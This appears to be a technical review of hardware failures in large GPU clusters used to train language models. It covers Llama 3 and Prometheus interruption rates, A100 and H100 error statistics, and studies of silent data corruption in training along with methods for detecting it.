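Wang and colleagues built Farron, a system that tests processors by heating them and giving more time to the test programs that have found faults before. A round took about one hour and caught more of the known errors on six faulty processors. To prevent faults that occur only at high temperatures, Farron briefly slows the workload whenever the chip gets too hot. In a simulation, these slowdowns totaled less than a second per hour.

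Vavelidou and colleagues favour more varied tests. Their tool turns almost any program into a test by executing instructions twice and comparing the results. On these servers, a defective circuit often did not repeat its wrong result, probably because the state of the chip had changed slightly in between. In 24% of the detected errors, both results were wrong but differed from each other.

These checks found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same test programs. Ordinary data-centre programs, which have no built-in checks, revealed another 11. Comparing after every instruction made the programs take about 2.2 times as long to run. Comparing after every eighth instruction reduced that to about 1.6 times and missed few defective servers.

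The two approaches suit different faults. Alibaba's method works well on defects that resemble earlier ones, but it cannot prioritize a test that nobody has written. It also relies partly on the finding that tests fail when they use a defective instruction very often. Vavelidou and colleagues checked this on 22 servers whose defects only one program had detected. On 13 of them, another program used the failing instruction more often and still passed.

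### Estimates of what remains undetected

Nobody can count the faulty chips that pass every test, but several results from 2026 suggest there are many. Vavelidou and colleagues studied 20 servers that had already failed at least one test by Google or the manufacturer. Six made no detectable error in the new experiments, and the other 14 were each tested for more than 2,000 hours.

Manufacturers catch 95% to 99% of faults, according to a report by the news site Infobae on work at the University of Athens. If the faults they miss affect one chip in a thousand, then 2% to 10% of chips must have had such a fault before testing. A drop in the catch rate from 99% to 98% would double the number of faulty chips that reach the fleet.

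*SDCs in the Wild* reports that the usual way of testing GPUs that train large AI models, running short artificial programs, misses more than 60% of defective devices. Many GPUs that pass general stress tests still fail on particular data in one part of the chip.

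## How often AI accelerators fail, 2020 to 2026

GPU crashes are much easier to count than silent miscalculations. The best failure counts come from training large language models, where one failed GPU can stop thousands of others.

During training, each GPU handles part of the model or part of the data and computes gradients for the weights. The GPUs then combine their gradients, and none can begin the next step until all have finished, so if one fails, the rest wait. The operator replaces the faulty machine and restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, so the job also loses the work done since then.

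### Interruptions in Meta's training runs

In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, the job had 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or nearly eight a day. The GPUs ran for a total of about 21 million hours, so there was one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours.

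A GPU takes 5.8 years to run for 51,000 hours, but that is not its expected life, because many interruptions come from software, cables or other parts of the server, and a GPU often works again after a restart.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, or 35.3%. Meta's table lists this share as 30.1%, and many later articles copied that figure. The counts for all the causes add up to 419, so the mistake must be in the percentage. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72 interruptions, or 17.2%. Together, the two causes account for 52.5%.

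*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours or so, and the Llama 3 job's rate was 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day.

Hardware problems caused 78% of the interruptions in the later job. Memory was the most common cause, at 155 of 678 (22.9%). Faulty GPU computation fell to fourth, at 7.4%, which the Meta engineers credit to fixing specific faults and quickly removing misbehaving GPUs. The share caused by devices on the PCIe bus, which connects the parts of a server, rose from almost nothing to 18.0%, partly because a firmware bug made some solid-state drives refuse to write data. The bug was unrelated to wear, and an update could fix it.

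### The A100 and the H100 compared

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 448 A100s and 608 H100s in Delta, a computer system at the University of Illinois. The data cover 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours.

The table shows errors per million GPU-hours and leaves out memory management unit errors, which often come from bugs in users' programs.

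| Type of error | A100 count | A100 rate | H100 count | H100 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error that the error-correcting code cannot repair | 34 | 3.5 | 24 | 11.3 |
| GPU system processor | 3,857 | 401 | 3 | 1.4 |
| NVLink, the connection between GPUs | 1,922 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Communication with the power-management unit | 77 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPU lost from the system bus | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

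The memory error rate per GPU was 3.2 times as high on the H100 as on the A100. Most of this is due to memory size, because each H100 had 96 gigabytes, 2.4 times as much as the A100's 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's rate was about a third higher. With only 34 and 24 errors, the per-gigabyte difference could easily be chance, but the per-GPU difference is too large for that.

When a block of memory fails, the GPU can replace the faulty row with a spare one. The A100 and H100 each have up to 512 spare rows, although the H100 has far more memory. Replacement failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s. When it fails, the GPU can still stop the program that used the bad memory without stopping others. Together, the two methods kept the H100 usable after 92% of these memory errors, but the user's job usually crashed anyway.

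The rest of the hardware improved greatly. On the A100, the most troublesome part was the GPU system processor, a small processor that takes over work from the driver software. More than 99% of its errors recurred or left the GPU unusable until someone reset it. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to better drivers and to the design of these H100s, which share a module with the main processor. The result may therefore not apply to H100s on separate cards. The zero in the last row of the table is also weak evidence, because at the A100's rate the H100s would have had only about two such errors and an 11% chance of having none.

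A crash can keep a server offline for much longer than it takes to restart the program. One H100 memory error took its server offline for 19 hours, while another cleared in two minutes. Servers of both types were unavailable for an average of nine or ten minutes a day.

### The arithmetic of scale

A job on N GPUs is interrupted N times as often as a job on one, because the failure rates of separate chips add up. Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. If that rate is daily, 10,000 GPUs would average one failure a day, but about 37% of days would have none if failures are independent.

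Recovery also takes longer in a larger job. Salpekar and colleagues measured the steps:

- Finding replacement GPUs took up to five minutes, or much less if the operator kept some on standby.
- Reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

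Recovery took up to 10 minutes in total at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at that scale at 18 minutes, so a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%.

This share depends heavily on the failure rate. The table compares stalls of 10 and 3 minutes per failure at three failure rates for a job with 100,000 GPUs.

| Source of the rate | GPU-hours per interruption | Time between interruptions | Useful time, 10-minute stall | Useful time, 3-minute stall |
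|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues' figure for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes | 44% | 83% |
| Llama 3 | 51,000 | 30 minutes | 67% | 90% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 83,000 | 50 minutes | 80% | 94% |

The 18-minute figure is much worse than the 50 minutes you would expect from Meta's own 32,000-GPU job. Larger jobs may fail more often per GPU, for instance because they need longer network connections, but the paper does not explain the difference.

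The calculation also leaves out the work that the job has to repeat. Suppose that saving a checkpoint halts the job for S seconds, that C seconds pass between checkpoints, and that interruptions come every T seconds. The job spends a share S/C of its time on saving. Each interruption also wipes out half a checkpoint interval on average, which costs another C/(2T). The total is smallest when

C = √(2 × S × T)

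If saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and failures occur about every three hours on average, as for Llama 3, the best interval between checkpoints is about eight minutes, and about 4% of the time is lost. If failures occur every 18 minutes on average, the best interval is about two and a half minutes, and about 14% of the time is lost, in addition to the time spent on recovery.

### Letting the other replicas carry on

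Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the 100,000 GPUs into replicas, groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model and train on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops. The other replicas continue training and combine their gradients without it.

The repaired replica's weights are out of date because the healthy replicas kept training. Its GPUs copy the current weights directly from GPUs in the healthy replicas while the healthy replicas work on the next step. At the end of that step, the repaired replica contributes a gradient of zero and receives the sum of the others' gradients. It then applies the same update to the same weights, so its model matches the others.

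In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, and Salpekar and colleagues calculate that it raises useful time from 44% to 80%. The 3-minute stall alone would leave 83% of time useful. The difference may reflect the lost output of the replica under repair.

The effect on the model's quality is less certain. Steps with a missing replica use less data, which could make training less stable. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect on the final model, but they tested this with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated from there.

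### Prometheus and its spare GPUs

Meta plans to expand Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio, to about a million GPUs. The cluster at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to Meta's own account, which The Register reported and ServerNews relayed in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). A year later, the rate had fallen by 99% to about 11 a day.

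*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own post, reports a lower interruption rate for the training of the company's Muse Wonder models. These runs had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which improved to one per more than 54,000 after later firmware fixes. The first rate is about four interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, while eleven a day would be one per 17,500 GPU-hours. The numbers may cover different periods or jobs. Either way, the cluster is now roughly as reliable per GPU as the Llama 3 job, or somewhat worse.

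Part of the difficulty comes from the connections. Prometheus groups its GPUs in sets of 72 that work almost like a single processor, whereas Meta's earlier systems linked only eight. Each set has 5,184 high-speed signal connections, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. A slightly weak signal can force a link to restart, so Meta now monitors the links constantly and stress-tests them before putting a system into service.

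Meta uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs at a time and keeps the other eight running as spares. A failure still interrupts the job, but a spare can take over at once. If 1% of GPUs were out of action at any moment, independently of each other, all the GPUs in a set of 64 without spares would be working only 53% of the time (0.99^64). With eight spares, at least 64 would almost always be working.

The spares have to be in the same set because the 64 GPUs split the layers of one model between them and exchange data constantly, so a spare on the other side of the building would be too slow. The reserve is expensive because 11% of the GPUs are idle even when nothing is wrong. Cui and colleagues estimated that a large job on Delta would need only 5% extra capacity, which would cost more than $1 million a month in their example.

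NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* describes an experimental alternative in which the remaining GPUs in a set divide the failed GPU's work. This requires fewer spares, but the model has to be rearranged across the GPUs after every failure.

Lee and colleagues report that more than 85% of the time in Muse Wonder's first training phase was useful, and more than 90% in the later reinforcement learning phase. The figure for the 32,000-GPU job was 95–97%. These shares may not be comparable, because the definition of productive time is open to interpretation, according to a Meta study quoted in Lockwood's *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*.

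At one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, a job running on a million GPUs would be interrupted every three minutes. At Meta's target of one per 100,000 GPU-hours, it would still be interrupted every six minutes, so it could not restart from scratch each time.

### The same few machines

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, on which a group of Korean companies trained a language model in 2025. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours. Five involved NVLink, and two each involved memory, GPUs that their servers could no longer detect, and unreachable servers.

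Over 73 days, operators excluded some servers from training jobs because of known or suspected problems. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Some exclusions were precautions, so the total doesn't show how many servers were broken.

Two of those three servers had slowed down rather than crashed. A slowdown can be worse than a crash because the GPUs wait for each other at every step, so one slow server delays the whole job, and it may not produce an error message. Operators noticed the slow servers only by comparing the speeds of different training sessions. Other groups have found such delays in 42.5% to 59% of the large jobs they studied, though one group attributed most of its delays to uneven workloads rather than bad hardware.

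Automatic restarts helped with ordinary failures. Lablup's system retried about every 11 minutes, and a third of its 12 series of retries succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. The sample is small, and retrying cannot fix a broken server.

### Early failures or wear

Most of this evidence points to early failures, the first part of the bathtub curve, rather than wear. The interruption rate at Prometheus fell steeply in the first year, whereas wear would have made it rise. A Meta presentation (Rabinovitsj, in *Resilient AI*) similarly explains that the company saw more early failures in its GPU clusters because it bought the hardware early. A few servers also cause much of the trouble, which suggests individual defects, because ordinary wear would affect machines of the same age more evenly.

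The chips may still have been ageing even though the failure rate fell. Meta was fixing firmware, replacing bad links and changing its software, and these improvements could have hidden a slow increase in hardware failures. To check, researchers would need the failure rate of individual GPUs by age, with the software held constant.

The Delta study comes closest to measuring how many GPUs fail permanently. Delta's operators replaced four of the 448 A100s in 895 days, all because they no longer started, and two of the 608 H100s in 146 days, both because of memory faults. That is about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year. Too few GPUs were replaced to show that the H100s failed more often. If the rates stayed constant for six years, about 2% of the A100s and 5% of the H100s would need replacing.

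These rates may not hold as the GPUs age, because the observations stop after two and a half years, long before the wear described in the section on chip wear would normally set in. Delta's GPUs also ran under mild conditions. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that liquid cooling kept their average temperatures at 37 to 40 °C, that none exceeded 49 °C, and that they were busy only 41–51% of the time on average. A chip at 70 °C would wear about ten times as fast as one at 40 °C, according to the Arrhenius equation with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts.

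### Heat and power swings

Temperature changes cause different damage from steady heat. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and a typical circuit board by about 15 millionths. When both warm by 40 °C, a point on the board 25 millimetres from the centre of the chip shifts by about 12 micrometres relative to the silicon. The solder between them bends each time and can eventually crack. Cui and colleagues cite these temperature cycles as one reason GPUs drop off the system bus.

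Engineers often describe this fatigue with the Coffin–Manson law:

N = A × ΔT^(−q)

N is the number of cycles before failure, ΔT is the temperature swing, and A is a constant for the material. For solder, q is around 2, so halving the swing makes a joint last about four times as many cycles.

Large training jobs can cause many thermal cycles, because thousands of GPUs start and stop together. The Llama 3 job had almost nine interruptions a day, including planned ones, or more than 3,000 a year at that pace. The GPUs cooled during each interruption and heated up again afterward, though a short stop cools them only partly. None of these studies measured how much the cycles shortened the GPUs' lives.

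During Llama 3 training, power use sometimes changed by tens of megawatts at once, which strained the data centre's electricity supply. ServerNews reports that Prometheus has the same problem when tens of thousands of GPUs start or finish a task together, and that the surges can overload power equipment. Outside temperatures at midday caused the Llama 3 GPUs to adjust their clock speed and voltage, but this changed training speed by only 1–2%.

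### How many years a GPU serves

The public argument over GPU lifetimes is mostly about money. A company spreads the cost of a GPU over the years it expects to use it, so a $30,000 GPU costs $5,000 a year over six years and $10,000 a year over three. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that the real useful life was two to three years and that technology companies were overstating their profits. Nvidia replied that customers were still heavily using A100s from 2020.

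The two sides are partly talking about different things. Burry's argument is about how quickly new GPUs make old ones uncompetitive, but a GPU that is obsolete for training the largest models can still work perfectly, and its owner can move it to less demanding work, such as inference for smaller models. Whether that is profitable depends on the price of computing time and the cost of electricity. Hardwareluxx's figures for Prometheus suggest that the planned Vera Rubin systems will do only about 16–32% more peak arithmetic per watt than the GB200 systems two generations earlier, so electricity costs alone would not force owners to retire the older systems quickly.

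Many A100s still work, but this is also weak evidence of how many have failed, because broken ones are no longer there to count. Delta's replacement rates make it unlikely that most GPUs physically fail within three years under mild conditions. They can't show whether the same is true of GPUs that run hot and at full load, which the largest training jobs depend on.

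## Silent errors in the training of large models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Google estimated that a silent error disturbed the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent errors, or one every nine days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures and was the first detailed study of how real faulty hardware affects a language model in training.

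Salpekar and colleagues report that numerical problems caused 37 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs. These problems included NaNs and silent errors that engineers noticed when they evaluated the model. All 37 came from seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10^7. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

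ByteDance has found silent errors at a similar rate. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations while a model trains. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it detected 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a training job would have one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, or every 19 hours on 100,000. All 18 incidents came from lasting defects that caused repeated errors on the same GPUs, so cosmic rays were not the cause.

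### How a wrong number gets into the model

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong they are. A backward pass then computes the gradients, the GPUs average them, and the optimizer updates the weights. A one-time error during training can change the weights that every later step starts from, while one during inference affects one answer.

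Averaging gradients across GPUs weakens small errors. If 16 GPUs each hold a copy of the model and one gradient is wrong by 0.1, the average is wrong by about 0.006. Averaging does little against an error of 10^30, and a single NaN makes the whole average NaN.

Most training runs also use gradient clipping. The software calculates the norm of the gradients (the square root of the sum of their squares) and, if it exceeds a limit τ, multiplies every gradient by τ/norm. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that if one error makes the norm infinite, this factor becomes zero and the work every GPU did for that step is lost.

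The optimizer can also prolong the effect of an error. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m = β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), with decay rates β₁ and β₂ that are typically 0.9 and 0.999. It moves the weight by η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. If an error makes one gradient, g, a million times its normal size, m becomes about 0.1g and √v about 0.032g, so the weight moves by about 3.2 learning rates in that step and about 32 in total before m fades. Because √v fades far more slowly, the weight then barely moves for about 20,000 steps. If v becomes infinite, the weight never moves again. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall completely in this way when they switched off clipping.

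### Fifteen faulty servers beside fifteen healthy ones

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service because they gave wrong results in stress tests. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training. *SDCs in the Wild* reports the same pattern for ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs. Only a quarter showed errors in tests before deployment, and 40% first showed errors around a year later. A server can therefore pass every check at the start of a long training run and start producing errors before the end.

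The researchers paired each faulty server with a healthy one and ran the same training job on both. The compiler fixed the order of all operations, so any two healthy servers gave identical results down to the last bit, and any difference within a pair had to come from the fault. The researchers measured the fault's effect at three levels.

The most detailed test compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of a language model's layers, with the correct output. It then overwrote the faulty server's result with the correct one, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors in this test. In the forward pass, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong on the worst server, and about one in 10^14 on the best of the twelve. The errors came in bursts. In the worst step on one server, the wrong values differed from the correct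 ones by an average factor of almost 10^13, though correct values close to zero can inflate such a ratio.

At the next level, they let errors build up within one training step and compared the gradients:

noise-to-signal ratio = ‖g_faulty − g_healthy‖ / ‖g_healthy‖

The double bars stand for the norm. The ratio peaked at 5.1% on one server and never exceeded 3.7% on the other 14. Even servers with frequent errors therefore produced gradients that pointed in nearly the right direction.

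Finally, the researchers let the errors accumulate over a whole period of training. The loss curves of all 15 servers looked identical to the healthy server's, but the weights moved further and further from the healthy ones. One server matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then drifted. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most servers, although some made errors billions of times as often as others. The researchers conclude that an error mainly triggers the divergence, and that the shape of the loss surface (how the loss changes with the weights) then determines how fast the two models separate.

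Silent errors can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model trained on a healthy server answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, and a model trained on healthy hardware with the data shuffled differently answered 89.5%. The models from 14 faulty servers scored between 89.8% and 90.8%, and their answers differed from the healthy model's no more often than the reshuffled model's did.

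The remaining server's model scored 0%. Its loss had spiked too late in training to recover. Guessing would have given some correct answers, so the model had presumably stopped producing usable answers. The loss also spiked on a few other servers but recovered before training ended.

Errors had more influence in these experiments than they would in a large training job, because each faulty server did all of its model's computation instead of a tiny part. But the constant comparisons used to measure errors probably hid some of them by keeping the chips less busy. One server made very few errors in the most detailed test but had wrong gradients at every step in the gradient test.

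### Thousands of training runs with a simulated fault

With real faulty servers, researchers cannot choose where or when an error occurs. For *LLM-PRISM*, researchers from the University of Rochester, Nvidia and Duke University simulated permanent faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced these patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training two versions of the language model GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million weights. They completed 7,664 training runs from scratch. In each run, the fault had a fixed chance, between 0.1% and 100%, of corrupting any given step.

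They judged the finished models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model would have to guess the next one, so lower is better. Without faults, the smaller model reached 28.54. Repeated fault-free runs varied by up to 1%, so the researchers counted a run as unharmed if it ended within 1% of that value. Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of the runs were unharmed. For the smaller model, the results were:

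| Format | Unharmed | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The loss curves showed four kinds of outcome, which depended partly on a common safeguard. When training uses low-precision number formats, the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor so that small gradients do not round to zero. If the loss is NaN or infinity, the software skips that update and halves the scale factor.

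- In *spike-and-recover* runs, NaNs were rare. Each one cost a skipped step, and the loss soon returned to normal.
- In *spike-and-degrade* runs, NaNs came so often that the scale factor collapsed. Ten halvings in quick succession divide it by 1,024. The software skipped many of the updates, and the loss rose.
- *Silent degradation* produced no NaNs at all, but the loss settled above its normal level.
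- In *gradual drift*, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model.

FP8 runs either recovered or crashed, and none showed silent degradation or gradual drift. The paper ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because the surviving models were all close to normal, but FP8 also crashed most often. An operator might still prefer it, because a crash reveals that something is wrong.

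The paper attributes the crashes in the shorter formats to their narrower range of values. This explanation fits FP8 but not BF16, which has a far wider range than FP16. A more likely reason for BF16 is that a wrong exponent bit can produce a number near 10^38, which overflows in the next multiplication. In FP16, the same kind of error gives at most 65,504, which can pass through the network and damage the model without stopping the run.

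Faults that corrupted up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but damage appeared from 5% upwards. Even when the fault occurred at every step, the median FP16 run ended with a perplexity of 28.58, which is almost normal, but the worst 5% of these runs ended above 192. Faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones.

Errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm, because the GPUs averaged their gradients and the optimizer smoothed them over many steps. Errors in a layer's output, or in the gradients passed back between layers, caused the most crashes, because they spread through the model before any averaging.

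The researchers tested the larger model on filling in missing words in children's books and on working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. Models from spike-and-recover and gradual-drift runs scored lower than fault-free ones, even though their perplexity was nearly the same. Some of this gap could be ordinary variation between runs, since reshuffling the data in Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning tests moved accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points without any hardware fault.

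### Why a NaN check misses most wrong values

Checking for NaN and infinity takes little compute, so nearly every large training run does it. In *LLM-PRISM*, the check let many FP16 runs recover that would otherwise have crashed. It also limited the damage in surviving models, though some still ended with a perplexity far above normal.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Nvidia's simulation of faults in a GPU's logic gates, suggests that checking for NaN or infinity catches only a small part of the corruption. The simulated GPU ran 63 short test programs with permanent faults. About 25,000 of the runs ended in silent errors, with about 600 million wrong values in total. Of these values, 1.01% were NaN or infinity, 50.68% were zeros, and 48.31% were ordinary-looking numbers.

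NaNs and infinities are rare because they require every exponent bit to be 1, which usually takes several bit flips at once. The circuits that calculate exponents are also simpler than those for mantissas and produced fewer errors. There were many zeros, mostly because faults in the control circuits can stop a calculation from happening. The output memory initially held zeros, so a missing result left a zero. In a real training run, the same fault might leave old data there instead.

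A NaN check could catch more than 1.01% of faults, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN among them is enough to trigger the check. If each wrong value independently had a 1.01% chance of being NaN or infinity, 64% of faults that corrupted 100 values would produce at least one such value. Errors from the same fault tend to resemble each other, so the real share is probably lower.

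This also helps to explain why NaNs were common in *LLM-PRISM*. The circuit study looked at the output of one short program, but a training run continues for thousands of steps, so a fault has many chances to produce a very large but valid number. Such a number can overflow several layers later. The 1.01% therefore describes errors when they occur, and the training runs show their later effects.

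Evidence from large clusters suggests that silent errors are hard to detect during training. Most of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found raised no NaN or infinity alarm. One defective GPU described in *SDCs in the Wild* was typically wrong by less than 0.001. Monitoring the loss would not reveal such errors quickly either. When ByteDance engineers changed 10% of the values by 1% or 10% during training, the loss at first moved by less than 5%.

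The circuit study also found that wrong values often recurred at intervals of 2, 4, 8 or 16 within the groups of 32 parallel threads that GPUs use to run calculations. Meta's damaged block of 32 neighbouring weights is the size of one such group, though this may be a coincidence. Regular patterns like these could help engineers tell a hardware fault from a software bug.

### Lasting harm from errors in queries and keys

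Checking every calculation would take a lot of computation, so it helps to know which errors do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into each part of two small language models with 124 and 135 million weights. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps, then recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end.

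Attention uses three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values. Errors in the values or the feed-forward blocks caused the biggest spikes in the loss, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the most damage at the end of training.

The reason lies in how attention works. For each word, the model compares a query with the keys of the words it can draw on, which gives each of them a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares:

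output = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1 and values of 3 and 5. Their shares are 73% and 27%, and the output is about 3.5. If an error changes the second value from 5 to 5,000, the output jumps to about 1,347, which is easy to notice. If an error in a key instead changes the second score from 1 to 100, the second word gets a share of almost 100% and the output is 5. That output looks normal, but it leaves out the first word. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to suit the wrong mixture of words.

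Xia and colleagues use different checks for different parts of training. The GPU computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, the software compares how much each GPU's numbers grow across a layer with the median growth on the other GPUs. Before updating the weights, the software repeats the step if either check fails.

In the backward pass, the position of an error mattered less than the size of the gradient it hit. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of those bits to 1 makes the gradient larger. The method multiplies the loss by 2^15, which makes all gradients 32,768 times as large, then divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. A BF16 gradient of 2^−20, about one millionth, has an exponent field of 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fifth bit from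 the right multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the field is 122, or 01111010, and flipping the same bit divides the gradient by 65,536 instead. The top exponent bit is still 0, so a flip there would cause a huge error.

The researchers tested the whole method on two larger models, with 0.6 and about 1 billion weights, running on six GPUs. They injected 813 errors over 814 training steps, far more than any real cluster would have. With ten wrong values per error, the perplexity of the unprotected models rose by 4.0 and 5.4. With 100,000 wrong values, training broke down. The protected models ended within 0.2 of the fault-free perplexity in every test. Protection lengthened training by 1.65% for the larger model and 6.76% for the smaller one.

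*TrainSDC* assumes transient faults, which don't affect both calculations in the same way. A defective GPU that always makes the same mistake would compute the same wrong queries twice, and the fingerprints would match. This is a serious limitation, since all of the incidents in Lei and colleagues' study came from lasting defects. The method can still catch errors from lasting defects, because many defective GPUs err only occasionally. Lei and colleagues repeated one failing matrix multiplication 920,000 times and estimated an error rate of about two in a billion. On such a GPU, the second calculation would almost always be right.

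### Repeating a suspect step

Altenbernd and colleagues tried a simpler approach, which is to watch how much the weights change and repeat any step that looks wrong. They calculate R, the typical size of the updates in the group of weights that changes most, and compare its jump from one step to the next, ΔR, with the average jump μ early in training. Their software repeats the step if

ΔR > μ / (α × √ΔG)

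ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. A sudden rise in the norm therefore lowers the threshold. The software also repeats a step if the norm is NaN or infinite.

They tested this on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, each on a single GPU. They flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications during the backward pass, where faults had done the most harm. After 10,000 steps, the faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61 and the largest model's from 3.26 to 3.34. Repeating steps brought the losses back to 3.50 and 3.26. Without repetition, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. Detection slowed training by about 1%.

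Xia and colleagues tested the same detector and measured a slowdown of 11–12%. Altenbernd and colleagues may have measured a smaller slowdown because their training steps were much longer, which made the detector's fixed work per step a smaller share of the total. In the same comparison, the detector protected the models better against 100,000 wrong values than against ten, probably because small errors rarely change the updates enough to raise an alarm.

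Altenbernd and colleagues also switched off the injected fault when they repeated a step. With a real defect, the second attempt could fail too. Repeating the step on a different GPU would avoid this, but moving the data takes time.

### Reruns that must match to the last bit

Engineers can be certain that a difference between two identical calculations came from the hardware only if training is deterministic, meaning that the same data and starting weights always give exactly the same result. Ordinary training is not deterministic, because the order of additions can vary and rounding makes the order matter. In BF16, for instance, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

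Meta built a tool that runs the same deterministic training job on individual servers and compares the saved checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others has probably made a silent error. This comparison can reveal errors even when there is no NaN or crash.

ByteDance looks for faulty GPUs by repeating the real training job, because many of them fail only on particular data. *SDCs in the Wild* describes ten runs that engineers started from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of them, at different steps, and stayed normal in two. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time. In another case, a wrong result corrupted a word count, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

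ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, first splits the job into two copies that process the same data and compares their results at a few points. This narrows the search to a small group of GPUs and slows the replay by about 3%. Training can then resume on the other machines while the system compares every intermediate result within the suspect group. Checking every operation across the whole cluster would take almost eight times as long as normal training and can hide the fault by changing the timing on the chip. The system has handled 40 incidents. Deterministic training changed the normal step time by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

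Replay works poorly for finding rare errors. If a defective GPU fails in only one replay out of 10,000, finding it by replay alone would take about as much computing as training the model three times.

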